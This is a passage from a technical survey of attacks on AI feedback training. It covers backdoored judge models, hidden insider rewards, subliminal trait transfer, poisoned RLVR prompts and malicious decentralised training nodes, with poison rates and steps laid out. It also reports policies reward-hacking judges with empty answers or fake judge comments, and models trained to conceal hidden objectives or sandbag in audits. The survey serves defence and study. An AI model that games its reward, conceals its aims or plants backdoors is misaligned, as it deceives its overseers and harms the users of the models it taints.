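When an AI judge gives the reward, an attacker can target the judge instead of the preference data. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their 2026 survey of judge security and selected 45. They found that earlier surveys of AI judges mostly mentioned security briefly or not at all. They distinguish attacks on a judge from attacks that use a judge as a tool. In feedback training, an outsider might poison the judge's training data, while an insider who already controls the judge can use its scores to steer the policy. Training can also go wrong without an attacker, because the policy may come across answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

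### Poisoning the judge's training data

Developers can train a judge on scored answers. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in such a judge so that it gave high scores to answers containing a trigger. Their attacker also controls the model being evaluated and trains it to put the trigger in every answer. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 100,000 examples to rate answers from 1 to 5.

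Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data, or about 1,000 examples, tripled the score of the attacker's model. In the main experiments the poison rate was 10%, and the effect depended on what the attacker could change:

- Someone who publishes web pages can't choose the labels or decide which pages the developer collects. This attacker can still post very good answers that contain the trigger, so that the judge learns to associate the trigger with high scores. No label is false, but the attacker's score rose by 20%.
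- A malicious annotator also chooses the labels, and can give a bad answer with the trigger the top score.
- Someone who publishes a ready-made judge for others to download controls all of its training. This attacker poisoned only examples that had not already earned the top score, which taught the judge that the trigger mattered more than quality. The score rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5.

Other kinds of judge were also vulnerable. A safety filter with 10% of its training data poisoned classified toxic prompts as harmless 83% or 89% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Tong and colleagues found that averaging the weights of separately trained judges reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero without making the judge less accurate.

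These experiments concern judges that evaluate finished models. They show that a judge can contain a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would affect a policy trained on the judge's scores.

### A grader with a hidden aim

An insider can change what the judge rewards, so they don't need a trigger. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) simulated an employee or a misaligned AI model secretly trying to make another model fond of turkeys or the United Kingdom. The official purpose of the training was to make answers shorter. The study comes from LASR Labs, a research programme in London, and had not been peer reviewed.

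The researchers trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, using GRPO on 500 prompts. The reward favoured short, coherent answers, but a hidden part of it gave +1 for praising the target, turkeys, −1 for criticising them and 0 for not mentioning them. Only 0.1% of the examples in the source dataset mentioned turkeys, so the hidden part would almost always have been zero. The attacker therefore replaced some prompts with ones that encouraged the model to discuss turkeys.

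Replacing 125 of the prompts, or 25%, was enough to raise how often the model chose the target over an alternative from about 20% to more than 40%. The model also named turkeys as its favourite animal more often, but not the UK as its favourite country. As a side effect, its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Training for very short answers may explain part of the fall, but a developer would probably have investigated it.

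The researchers then tried three filters on the prompts before training. The table gives the share of poisoned prompts that each filter removed.

| Filter | Turkeys, specially written prompts | UK, specially written prompts | UK, prompts from the original dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model that looks for suspicious themes | 19% | 7% | 23% |
| Search for unusually frequent words | 32% | 11% | 6% |
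| Search for clusters of unusual meaning | 68% | 6% | 11% |

Removing 68% of the turkey prompts would reduce their share of the data from 25% to about 10%, while removing 6% of the specially written UK prompts would leave their share at about 24%. The model's preference for the target weakened after filtering in nearly every case, but removing 10% of all prompts at random had a similar effect, even though random removal leaves the poisoned share about the same and so should not weaken the attack. Draganov and colleagues therefore could not rule out that the weakening came from chance differences between training runs, although the filters consistently beat random removal in the turkey experiments.

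Stricter filters would flag more legitimate data. When the researchers set the word filter to flag 10% of clean data, it flagged 78% of a legitimate dataset of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. All three filters examined only the prompts, but in this experiment anyone who read the grading instructions would have seen the hidden reward for praise.

### Passing on a trait through unrelated text

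A less visible attack might use subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) adapts their method: researchers train a teacher model to prefer an animal, have it write sequences of numbers, filter the sequences and train a student model on them. The original study found that the student acquires the teacher's trait even after the filtering, according to the summary in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*.

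Draganov and colleagues tested this as an insider attack on supervised fine-tuning. They told a model to love the target while writing short answers, then removed every answer that openly referred to the target. The attack needed at least 75% of the data to be poisoned, far more than the attack through rewards. But the filters were almost useless against it, catching between 2% and 16% of the poisoned examples when removing examples at random would catch 10%.

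A biased judge can also pass on a trait through its choices alone. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* found this by having a neutral student write five number sequences for each prompt, then scoring each sequence by how much more likely it was under a biased judge than under a neutral one. These scores differ from an ordinary judge's verdicts because subtracting the neutral judge's result isolates the bias. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* points out that the subtraction removes everything the judges have in common, which accounted for 96% to 99.6% of their effect in its own experiments. Ordinary preference labels would still include this much larger shared part.

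The GRPO experiment in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* kept the full scores. The student wrote only numbers or invented syllables, but its preference still moved towards the judge's favourite animal, compared with a run in which the judge favoured a different one. According to the paper, the student picks up the trait when the judge gives higher scores to strings the student would be more likely to write if it liked the animal more. Judges built from other data or on another model favoured different strings, which would explain why they had no detectable effect.

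Choosing which preference pairs a model trains on can change its behaviour, even when a different model was used to choose them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects pairs from an existing dataset. The pairs appear unrelated to the intended trait, but training on them with DPO made five models more sycophantic or misaligned, including four unrelated to the model used for selection. A dataset publisher might therefore influence a model just by deciding which genuine pairs to include. The paper also presents a way to detect the effect by searching for a written instruction under which the model's preferences best match the selected pairs.

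### Wrong answers that judges accept

A judge model can reward empty answers even when nobody has tampered with it or its training data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared the policy's answers with reference answers and marked them correct or incorrect. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became stock phrases that introduced a solution without giving one, yet the judge consistently rewarded them.

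The researchers then tested ten empty responses of this kind, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of these responses that the judge accepted as correct. They measured the judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, using a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Agreement with people |
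|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. So testing a judge on ordinary answers doesn't reveal this weakness. Newer judges can have the same problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested 14 kinds of worthless answer on two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted a single meaningless symbol as the answer to 85% of problems, while the other accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 1.5%.

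Obvious remedies gave mixed results. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B models had the best balance of accuracy and resistance, and the 32B and 72B models were easier to fool. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's average false-positive rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7B model's from 13% to 40%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better for mathematics than for general reasoning. It cut the 72B model's rate from 88% to zero on one set of school mathematics problems, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions. A judge also often needs to see general reasoning questions to assess the answers.

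*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search for such responses. It searched among short pieces of text to which the judge model assigns high probability, because a policy might plausibly write these during training. The false-positive rate exceeded 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four datasets.

This is a worst-case figure because it counts a question if any string in a large pool (936 strings in one case) fools the judge. A typical single string worked on about 30% of questions. Each string also replaced the whole answer. When the researchers instead added the strings to the end of a wrong solution, the rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, 27.5% for a small Llama model and 58% for Omni-Judge, a specialised judge.

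### Why the policy also has to find the loophole

Such a test may not predict whether a judge is safe to train against. Omni-Judge accepted at least one string from the pool on over 96% of problems in three mathematics datasets. A small policy trained against it did not collapse, because the policy never discovered these strings. General-Verifier accepted the strings on fewer than 4% of questions, but all five training runs against it collapsed. When a solution stopped before reaching an answer, this judge made up an answer and approved it.

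GRPO can reinforce only what the policy writes. Lyu and colleagues therefore measure a loophole by its exposure, the number of wrongly rewarded answers it should produce in each training step:

$$E=N\,p\,a.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern, and $a$ is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.1% of answers has an exposure of 0.23. A pattern that the judge accepts 30% of the time and that appears in 3% of answers has an exposure of 2.3, so training would reward it ten times as often.

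To test the idea, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. The policy rarely wrote any of the 14 patterns on its own, so they first added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs.

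Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. At the start of training, the judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, compared with about 65% of answers to easy ones. GRPO gives an accepted exploit a larger advantage when most other answers in its group fail. Lyu and colleagues calculate that this advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

Exposure predicts only which loophole the model exploits first, because a pattern that the judge accepts more often can take over later. Blocking a single pattern doesn't help much. When the researchers blocked the pattern that had taken hold first in an earlier run, the model began exploiting a different one only 10 or 20 steps later.

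The evidence covers one small policy, 14 known patterns and runs of 300 steps. Without the added examples, the policy's exposure was about 70 times too low for exploitation, and no exploitation occurred in the three control runs. A larger policy, or one trained for longer, might find other patterns.

Lyu and colleagues' method suggests a possible attack, though they did not study deliberate attacks. In each of six runs, they added two patterns to 60 to 76 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples (3% to 3.8%), and the policy exploited one of the patterns. Someone who could add that many examples might be able to choose which flaw the policy learns to exploit in a judge that has not been tampered with.

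The need for exposure also makes a backdoor like the one in *BadJudge* harder to use to steer a policy. If the policy wrote the trigger once in a million answers, a run of 300 steps with 256 answers each would have only a 7% chance of containing it. Putting the trigger in the prompt wouldn't help if the judge gave every answer the top score, because every advantage in the group would be zero. The attacker would need a trigger that the policy often writes, a way to poison the policy's fine-tuning data too, or a backdoor that makes the judge prefer worse answers on triggered prompts.

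### Retraining the judge on its failures

Developers can train a judge to reject the answers that fooled it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a model, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained a new 7-billion-parameter judge on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. Its average false-positive rate on the ten empty responses was 0.1%, although none of the ten was among the added examples. Its agreement with people was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's.

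The automated search by Li and colleagues later found strings that this type of judge accepted on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset. They also retrained judges on their own strings. This reduced a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge's false-positive rate on unfamiliar strings from 98% to 0.4%. Omni-Judge's rate rose from 30% to 32% because one kind of string dominated its training examples. Giving all nine kinds equal weight lowered the rate to 10%.

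Li and colleagues then used the Qwen judge to train a small policy with 0.5 billion parameters. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly rewarded at least 200 of its 8,000 answers. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed on one mathematics dataset and 3 of 10 on another. None of the 20 runs with the retrained judge collapsed. On the first dataset, the average number of wrongly rewarded answers fell from 655 to 42, and the policy's true accuracy was somewhat higher.

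Most of the original judge's errors in these runs came from rewarding blank answers. The retrained judge almost stopped making this error, although its training had targeted other kinds of response. However, two of the ten runs on the first dataset still ended with very short answers. A 7-billion-parameter policy exploited even the original judge less, because it could solve more of the problems. In each of three runs, the judge wrongly rewarded 96 to 191 of its answers.

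### Adding a critic

Retraining the judge addresses failures that developers already know about. The debate training that Kenton and colleagues presented in August 2026 leaves the judge unchanged and adds a critic. The policy writes a solution to a mathematics problem, a copy of the policy argues that the solution is wrong, and the judge reads both before voting. The solver's reward is still the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's reward is the share against it. Training improves the policy in both roles.

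Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. The judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as at the start. Training with known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the later decline may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

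Debate also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its explanations to 50 words. Letting the author reply to the critic raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. But the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution.

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms became much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. They describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which the policy became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with false objections. Kenton and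 colleagues point out that the policy in that study could already solve most of the problems, which had been made harder by limiting its reasoning.

Debate is slower than ordinary training, since half of each batch trains the critic and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. They tested it only on mathematics, where problems have definite answers. On questions of judgement, persuasive but false arguments may be harder for the judge to recognise. The experiments also used a judge that nobody had tampered with. A critic's arguments would be little help if someone had backdoored the judge or rewritten its instructions.

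## Backdoors when rewards come from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses automatic checks, so an attacker has no preference labels to flip and no AI judge to persuade. But the attacker may still be able to tamper with the prompts, the reference answers or the checking software, and in some systems the model's answers.

### The argument that checks are safer

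Sanderson and colleagues explain in an appendix why they left GRPO out of their poisoning experiments. They describe it as scoring answers with a fixed rule instead of a reward model, and call it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". With this setup, there are no outside preference labels for an attacker to corrupt.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result. It depends on rewards coming from automatic checks, not on the use of GRPO, which can also work with a reward model or an AI judge. Sanderson and colleagues also assume that one trusted provider runs the training.

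Automatic checks can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. They arise in the reference answers, in the step that extracts and compares an answer, in the checker or tests themselves, and through any access that lets the policy alter the checker. Most of these errors are accidental, but someone who can edit a reference answer or a test could introduce one deliberately.

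The kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it makes one. In one study in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the flips. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a particular word. The policy learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. An attacker with access to the checker could therefore do far more damage with one consistent flaw than with many random errors.

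### Rewarding the right answer and the wrong behaviour

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor without using any of those four points. Their attacker can add prompts with correct reference answers to the training data, but can't change the checker or write the policy's answers.

Each poisoned prompt combined a checkable task, such as a mathematics problem, with a harmful request. The researchers designed the prompts so that the model would tend to answer both parts or refuse both. The checker scored only the solution to the task, so a response that solved the problem and complied with the harmful request earned the reward, while a complete refusal earned nothing.

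Suppose the policy writes eight answers to such a prompt. Three solve the problem and comply with the harmful request, and five refuse to do either. Each compliant answer gets a reward of 1 and each refusal gets 0, so GRPO assigns them advantages of +1.29 and −0.77 respectively. Training then makes compliance more likely. The checker scored every answer correctly, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the attack.

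The policy would learn nothing from a group of eight refusals, so the attack needs a model that sometimes complies. Guo and colleagues found that safety-trained models do produce harmful answers when sampled enough times, and their prompts made such answers more frequent during training. When the researchers left out one of their steps for selecting prompts, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 59.0% to 9.3%, so 200 arbitrary prompts of this kind would probably not be enough.

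### What 200 prompts did

The researchers added 200 poisoned prompts to about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks, so about 2.4%, 1.5% or 2.0% of the training prompts were poisoned. The abstract's figure of "less than 2%" is too low for mathematics. They trained for five passes with eight answers per prompt, so the policy wrote about 8,000 answers to poisoned prompts in each run.

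The table shows the results for two of the five models after training on mathematics.

| Model and measure | Original | Trained on clean data | Trained on clean and poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: attack success rate | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: safety score without the trigger | 35.0 | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: mathematics score | 61.1 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama3-8B: attack success rate | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |
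| Llama3-8B: safety score without the trigger | 27.6 | 22.6 | 22.1 |
| Llama3-8B: mathematics score | 32.2 | 37.9 | 38.1 |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved almost the same as models trained only on clean data. Llama's safety score fell by 5.5 points, compared with 5.0 after clean training. Mathematics scores improved as in a normal run, and the overall reward had no obvious irregularities during training.

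According to the abstract, the trigger "degrades safety performance by an average of 73%". This figure doesn't match the paper's results. Across the five models and three tasks, the attack success rate averaged 69% after mixed training, up from 14% for the original models. That is a rise of 55 percentage points, or a 64% fall in the share of requests on which the attack failed.

Even the 55-point increase needs careful reading, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if any of eight answers to a request was harmful. If every request were equally likely to get a harmful answer, a success rate of 67.1% would require only 13% of individual answers to be harmful. The true share is probably higher, because some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful answer.

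The original models' figures also seem to come from requests without the trigger. A separate breakdown for Qwen2.5-7B covers three public sets of harmful requests. On average, these requests succeeded against the original model 14% of the time without the trigger and 23% with it. With the trigger, they succeeded against the backdoored model 65% of the time. The trigger therefore works partly as an ordinary jailbreak, and training accounts for about 42 percentage points of the increase in this test, which is still a large effect for 200 prompts.

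Adding more ordinary data barely weakened the attack when the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same. This is further evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data. However, ordinary mathematics problems contain no harmful requests, so training on them doesn't teach the policy to refuse such requests.

Guo and colleagues also compared their attack with poisoned supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needed about 50 examples to have a similar effect on familiar kinds of request, but its backdoor generalised less well. On tests of harmful actions by AI agents and harmful code, 200 fine-tuning examples produced a success rate of 38.9%, compared with 81.9% for 200 RLVR prompts. Four defences applied after training lowered the RLVR backdoor's success rate only from 68.9% to between 56.5% and 61.5%.

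The attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge is easier to detect than a short phrase. A harmful request would also stand out more in a mathematics dataset than in harmlessness data. The largest model in the main tests had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how a much larger commercial model would respond.

### Labels are not the only input

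The two papers are compatible because Sanderson and colleagues considered an attacker who flips preference labels, while Guo and colleagues' attacker supplied prompts. A fixed reference answer prevents this second attacker from having a wrong solution marked as correct, but it doesn't restrict the instructions in the prompt or the rest of the response. The appendix's claim therefore holds for preference labels but not for poisoning in general.

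Guo and colleagues' comparison with RLHF supports Sanderson and colleagues' main experiments. Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the preference data for a reward model and trained a policy with PPO, as Rando and Tramèr had done. The backdoor was harder to plant this way than with SFT or RLVR. Automatic checks gave the attacker a more reliable reward than a poisoned reward model did.

Training on clean checks may also leave earlier tampering in place. Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoors were suppressed by clean preference pairs that rewarded safe answers to harmful requests, and a set of mathematics problems contains no such pairs. Zhang found that the pretraining backdoors described earlier also survived a final stage of clean RLVR in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On prompts without the trigger, these models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.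 In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to restore a backdoored model's coding ability, and the backdoor remained.

### Answers from untrusted machines

In ordinary GRPO the policy generates its own answers, so an attacker can influence them only indirectly. Decentralised GRPO removes this protection because several independent machines, or nodes, generate answers and share them, and each node then trains its own model on the whole collection. Sharing text requires much less communication than sharing changes to a model's parameters, so the arrangement appeals to groups without a large data centre.

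Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested what happens when some nodes are malicious. In the main experiments, one of four nodes was malicious and the other three trained honest copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The malicious node submitted answers that passed the check but contained unwanted text in a part the check ignored. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the honest models learned the unwanted text along with the solution.

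The researchers tried four attacks and averaged each over five runs:

- An irrelevant phrase inserted into the reasoning appeared in almost 100% of the honest models' answers after about 40 training steps.
- A false sum, 2 + 2 = 5, reached a success rate of about 90%. The attacker's own answers still ended with the right result, but the honest models became less accurate on problems that involved this sum.
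- Code that loads a software library under the attacker's control appeared in more than 50% of answers. The attacker could add harmful functions to such a library after the model's release.
- Unnecessarily long but correct answers more than doubled the length of the honest models' answers, which would make the trained model more expensive to run.

The attacker has more influence early in training, when fewer honest answers pass the check. Suppose three of the twelve answers in a group come from the malicious node. If those three pass and the nine honest ones fail, each malicious answer has an advantage of +1.73. If six of the honest answers also pass, the advantage drops to +0.58. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model fit this pattern, since most attacks took longer to succeed on the more capable model.

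The attack's success also depends on how nodes share the work. When all nodes answer the same prompts, honest answers compete with malicious ones, and the attack fails if the malicious share is very low. When each node answers its own prompts, the attacker controls entire groups of answers, and the false-sum attack remained effective with fewer malicious nodes. Hiding the reference answers from the nodes did not help, because the attacker could generate several solutions and use the most common result.

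Blagoev and colleagues tested two main defences. One requires all nodes to hold the same model, so that each can check whether every token in an incoming answer is among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. This check stopped the inserted phrase and the malicious code, but not the false sum or the long answers, which the model could plausibly have written itself.

The other defence adds an AI judge and multiplies its verdict by the result of the check:

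$$r=r_{\text{check}}\times r_{\text{judge}}.$$

Both factors are 0 or 1, so an answer earns a reward only if it is correct and the judge finds nothing malicious in it. A 14-billion-parameter judge stopped the phrase and code attacks completely. The false sum spread for about 50 steps before the honest models unlearned it, and the long answers still got through. The table gives the share of answers that different judges accepted in a separate test.

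| Answers | 14B judge with reasoning | 14B judge without reasoning | 7B judge with reasoning | 32B judge with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the false sum | 1.5% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| With the inserted phrase | 3.8% | 86% | 38% | 37% |
| Honest | 74.8% | 95% | 83.2% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most inserted phrases also rejected a quarter of the honest answers. The largest judge accepted nearly all the honest answers but missed more than a third of the inserted phrases, often because it didn't note in its reasoning that they were irrelevant. None of the attackers tried to fool the judges, so these figures may overstate how well a judge would protect against an attacker who did.

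A KL penalty gave little protection at either strength the researchers tried, and it slowed normal learning. A limit on answer length could contain the long-answer attack, but developers would have to choose a different limit for each kind of task.

Most developers don't accept answers from strangers, and Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active decentralised system that paid participants. Sanderson and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their claim. Sharing the training work can also expose the model itself to attack. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* describes an attacker who controls one stage of the computation but not the dataset.

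### Combining checks with human and AI feedback

The judge in Blagoev and colleagues' defence inspected parts of the answer that the check did not cover. A developer could protect against Guo and colleagues' attack similarly, by adding a safety score to the check's result. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point and an answer with no harmful content earns $w$ points.

| Response to a poisoned prompt | Check | Safety | Total if $w=0.5$ | Total if $w=2$ |
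|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem and complies with the harmful request | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses both | 0 | $w$ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Solves the problem and refuses the harmful request | 1 | $w$ | 1.5 | 3 |

If safety has a low weight in the reward, full compliance still gets a higher reward than full refusal. The best response gets the highest reward whether the weight is low or high, but GRPO can reinforce it only if the policy sometimes writes it, and the attacker's prompts discourage that. The outcome therefore depends on both the weight and the accuracy of whatever provides the safety score.

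This protection works only if both rewards apply to the same answer. The developers of the Indic-language model described earlier planned to split their prompts between an AI judge and automatic checks. With that split, a poisoned mathematics problem would go only to the automatic checker, so nothing would score the harmful part of the response. Good safety labels on prompts without the trigger might not help.

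Mixing rewards also brings back the labels and judges whose absence made pure RLVR look safer. Gupta and Joshi describe how the method is spreading from mathematics and code to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where developers rely on rubrics and AI judges. In those areas, outside judgement often does enter the training.

A developer who suspects a problem also needs evidence from outside the automatic check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR (2026)* shows that there are limits on what a developer can detect from a checker's feedback alone. In Guo and colleagues' attack, the checker's feedback contained no errors. Guo and colleagues did not test whether later preference training that rewards refusals would suppress their backdoor.

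## Detecting and removing tampering after training

A developer may learn of possible tampering only after training a model, for example when a labelling company reports a break-in. Ordinary tests are unlikely to show whether the model was tampered with, because a hidden behaviour appears only under a condition the developer doesn't know. Zhang's agents with pretraining backdoors did as well on normal tasks as agents trained on clean data.

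Deliberately provoking a model may not reveal tampering. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. One version, for instance, left out warnings about obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking each model, such as writing the start of its answer or asking it to play another character. The misbehaviour appeared about as often in these models as in control models, which had learned to behave well whatever their instructions.

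### What a tampered model might do

Banerjee divides attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which gives it a particular harmful behaviour. Benchmarks are more likely to reveal sabotage than subversion. The table divides subversion into four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Produced by tampering with feedback? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | Yes | Rando and Tramèr used preference labels, and Guo and colleagues used prompts with automatic checks |
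| Slanted opinion | Yes | Baumgärtner and colleagues added preference pairs that praised a subject, along with fine-tuning examples |
| Unsafe tool use by an agent | Partly | Guo and colleagues' backdoor made models comply with harmful requests to agents, but most hidden commands came from fine-tuning or pretraining |
| Hidden service to one party | Not in these experiments | Researchers have created narrow versions by fine-tuning, and the broad version is a projection |

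An agent can learn hidden tool use without feedback training. In *SilentCall*, supervised fine-tuning was enough, and a second stage with rewards was optional. The agent's reply never mentioned the hidden call, so a developer would have to inspect the agent's tool calls as well as its replies.

A secret loyalty can be a backdoor that serves a particular beneficiary, as in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), where the loyalty activates only under a private condition. Banerjee was more worried about a model that pursues an attacker's interests in many situations without a trigger. He thought current models lacked the awareness and skill to do this but future ones would probably have them.

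Banerjee points out that a rare trigger keeps a backdoor hidden but also limits its effect to the few conversations that contain the trigger. He also describes an apparent accident in which the name of a well-known jailbreak writer was enough to switch off the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4. This happened because the model's training data from the social network X contained so many of the writer's prompts. The source was public text rather than feedback, and Banerjee knew of no evidence that the writer had intended it.

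### A contest to recover triggers

A developer who recovered an unknown trigger could confirm the backdoor and see what it does. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to recover triggers from models poisoned through RLHF. The organisers used Rando and Tramèr's method to plant a different trigger in each of five 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models. They poisoned 25% of the preference data, five times the rate in the original attack, to make every backdoor strong.

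Each team received the five models, the harmlessness dataset, some starting code and a reward model trained on clean data. For each model, the team had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any request, made the answers as harmful as possible. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

The score was the sum of the five models' average rewards, so a lower score meant more harmful answers.

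| String added to the requests | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's strings | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's strings | −29.7 |
| Winning team's strings | −33.4 |
| The real triggers | −37.7 |

The winners' triggers scored 91% of the way from no trigger to the real ones. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. But random strings scored about 17% of the way in the organisers' own test, and four of the 12 teams did no better.

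For one model, the winners found a string that shared no tokens with the real trigger but made the model's answers more harmful than the trigger did. A search like this can find a way around a model's safeguards without finding the trigger the attacker planted. If the developer didn't already know that the model contained a backdoor, finding such a string wouldn't prove it, because the string could be an ordinary jailbreak.

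The two best teams could also compare five models trained from the same starting model with different triggers, which a developer could rarely do. Training on a trigger changes the numbers the model uses to represent the trigger's tokens, so the teams looked for tokens whose numbers differed most between the models. For four of the models, this reduced the winners' search from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. With 60 candidates, there are about 780 million possible strings of five tokens, compared with about $3\times10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. The third-placed team used a different method and covered only 65% of the distance. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that developers are unlikely to have several matching models and call for methods that work without them.

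### Auditing for an unknown aim

Teams in the contest knew that every model would produce harmful answers after its trigger, but investigators in an audit may not know what kind of behaviour to look for.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested such an audit in 2025. They trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this, even when asked about it. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses a version of the model built on Llama 3.3 70B, explains that the biases were fictional, so a reviewer could not recognise the exploitation just by reading the answers.

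*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective found it. Its summary omits what access each team had to the model, so it can't explain why the fourth team failed. The study also had no harmless decoys, unlike a later game at the UK AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors in that game, who were looking for models that hid their abilities, classified only one of five models correctly, or two when they could also train the models.

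Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well an AI investigator could find hidden behaviours in models. They fine-tuned 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about its behaviour. Through ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used another AI model to write many different texts for the audited model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting the models' internal activity were less effective.

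The best tools lost most of their advantage on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then learned to conceal it through KTO, the method Hillel and colleagues used to train on user ratings. KTO concealed the behaviours better than supervised fine-tuning did. The researchers did not plant these behaviours by tampering with feedback, but the result suggests that an attacker who controls the feedback could also use it to make a planted behaviour harder to find.

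### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic backdoor scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026. The scanner needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger, no second model and no further training. It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples used to plant the backdoor.

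The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then often reproduces fragments of its training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner collects 510 outputs, looks for pieces of text that recur in them and gives each candidate trigger $x$ a score:

$$L(x)=\text{average over test prompts of }\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\big].$$

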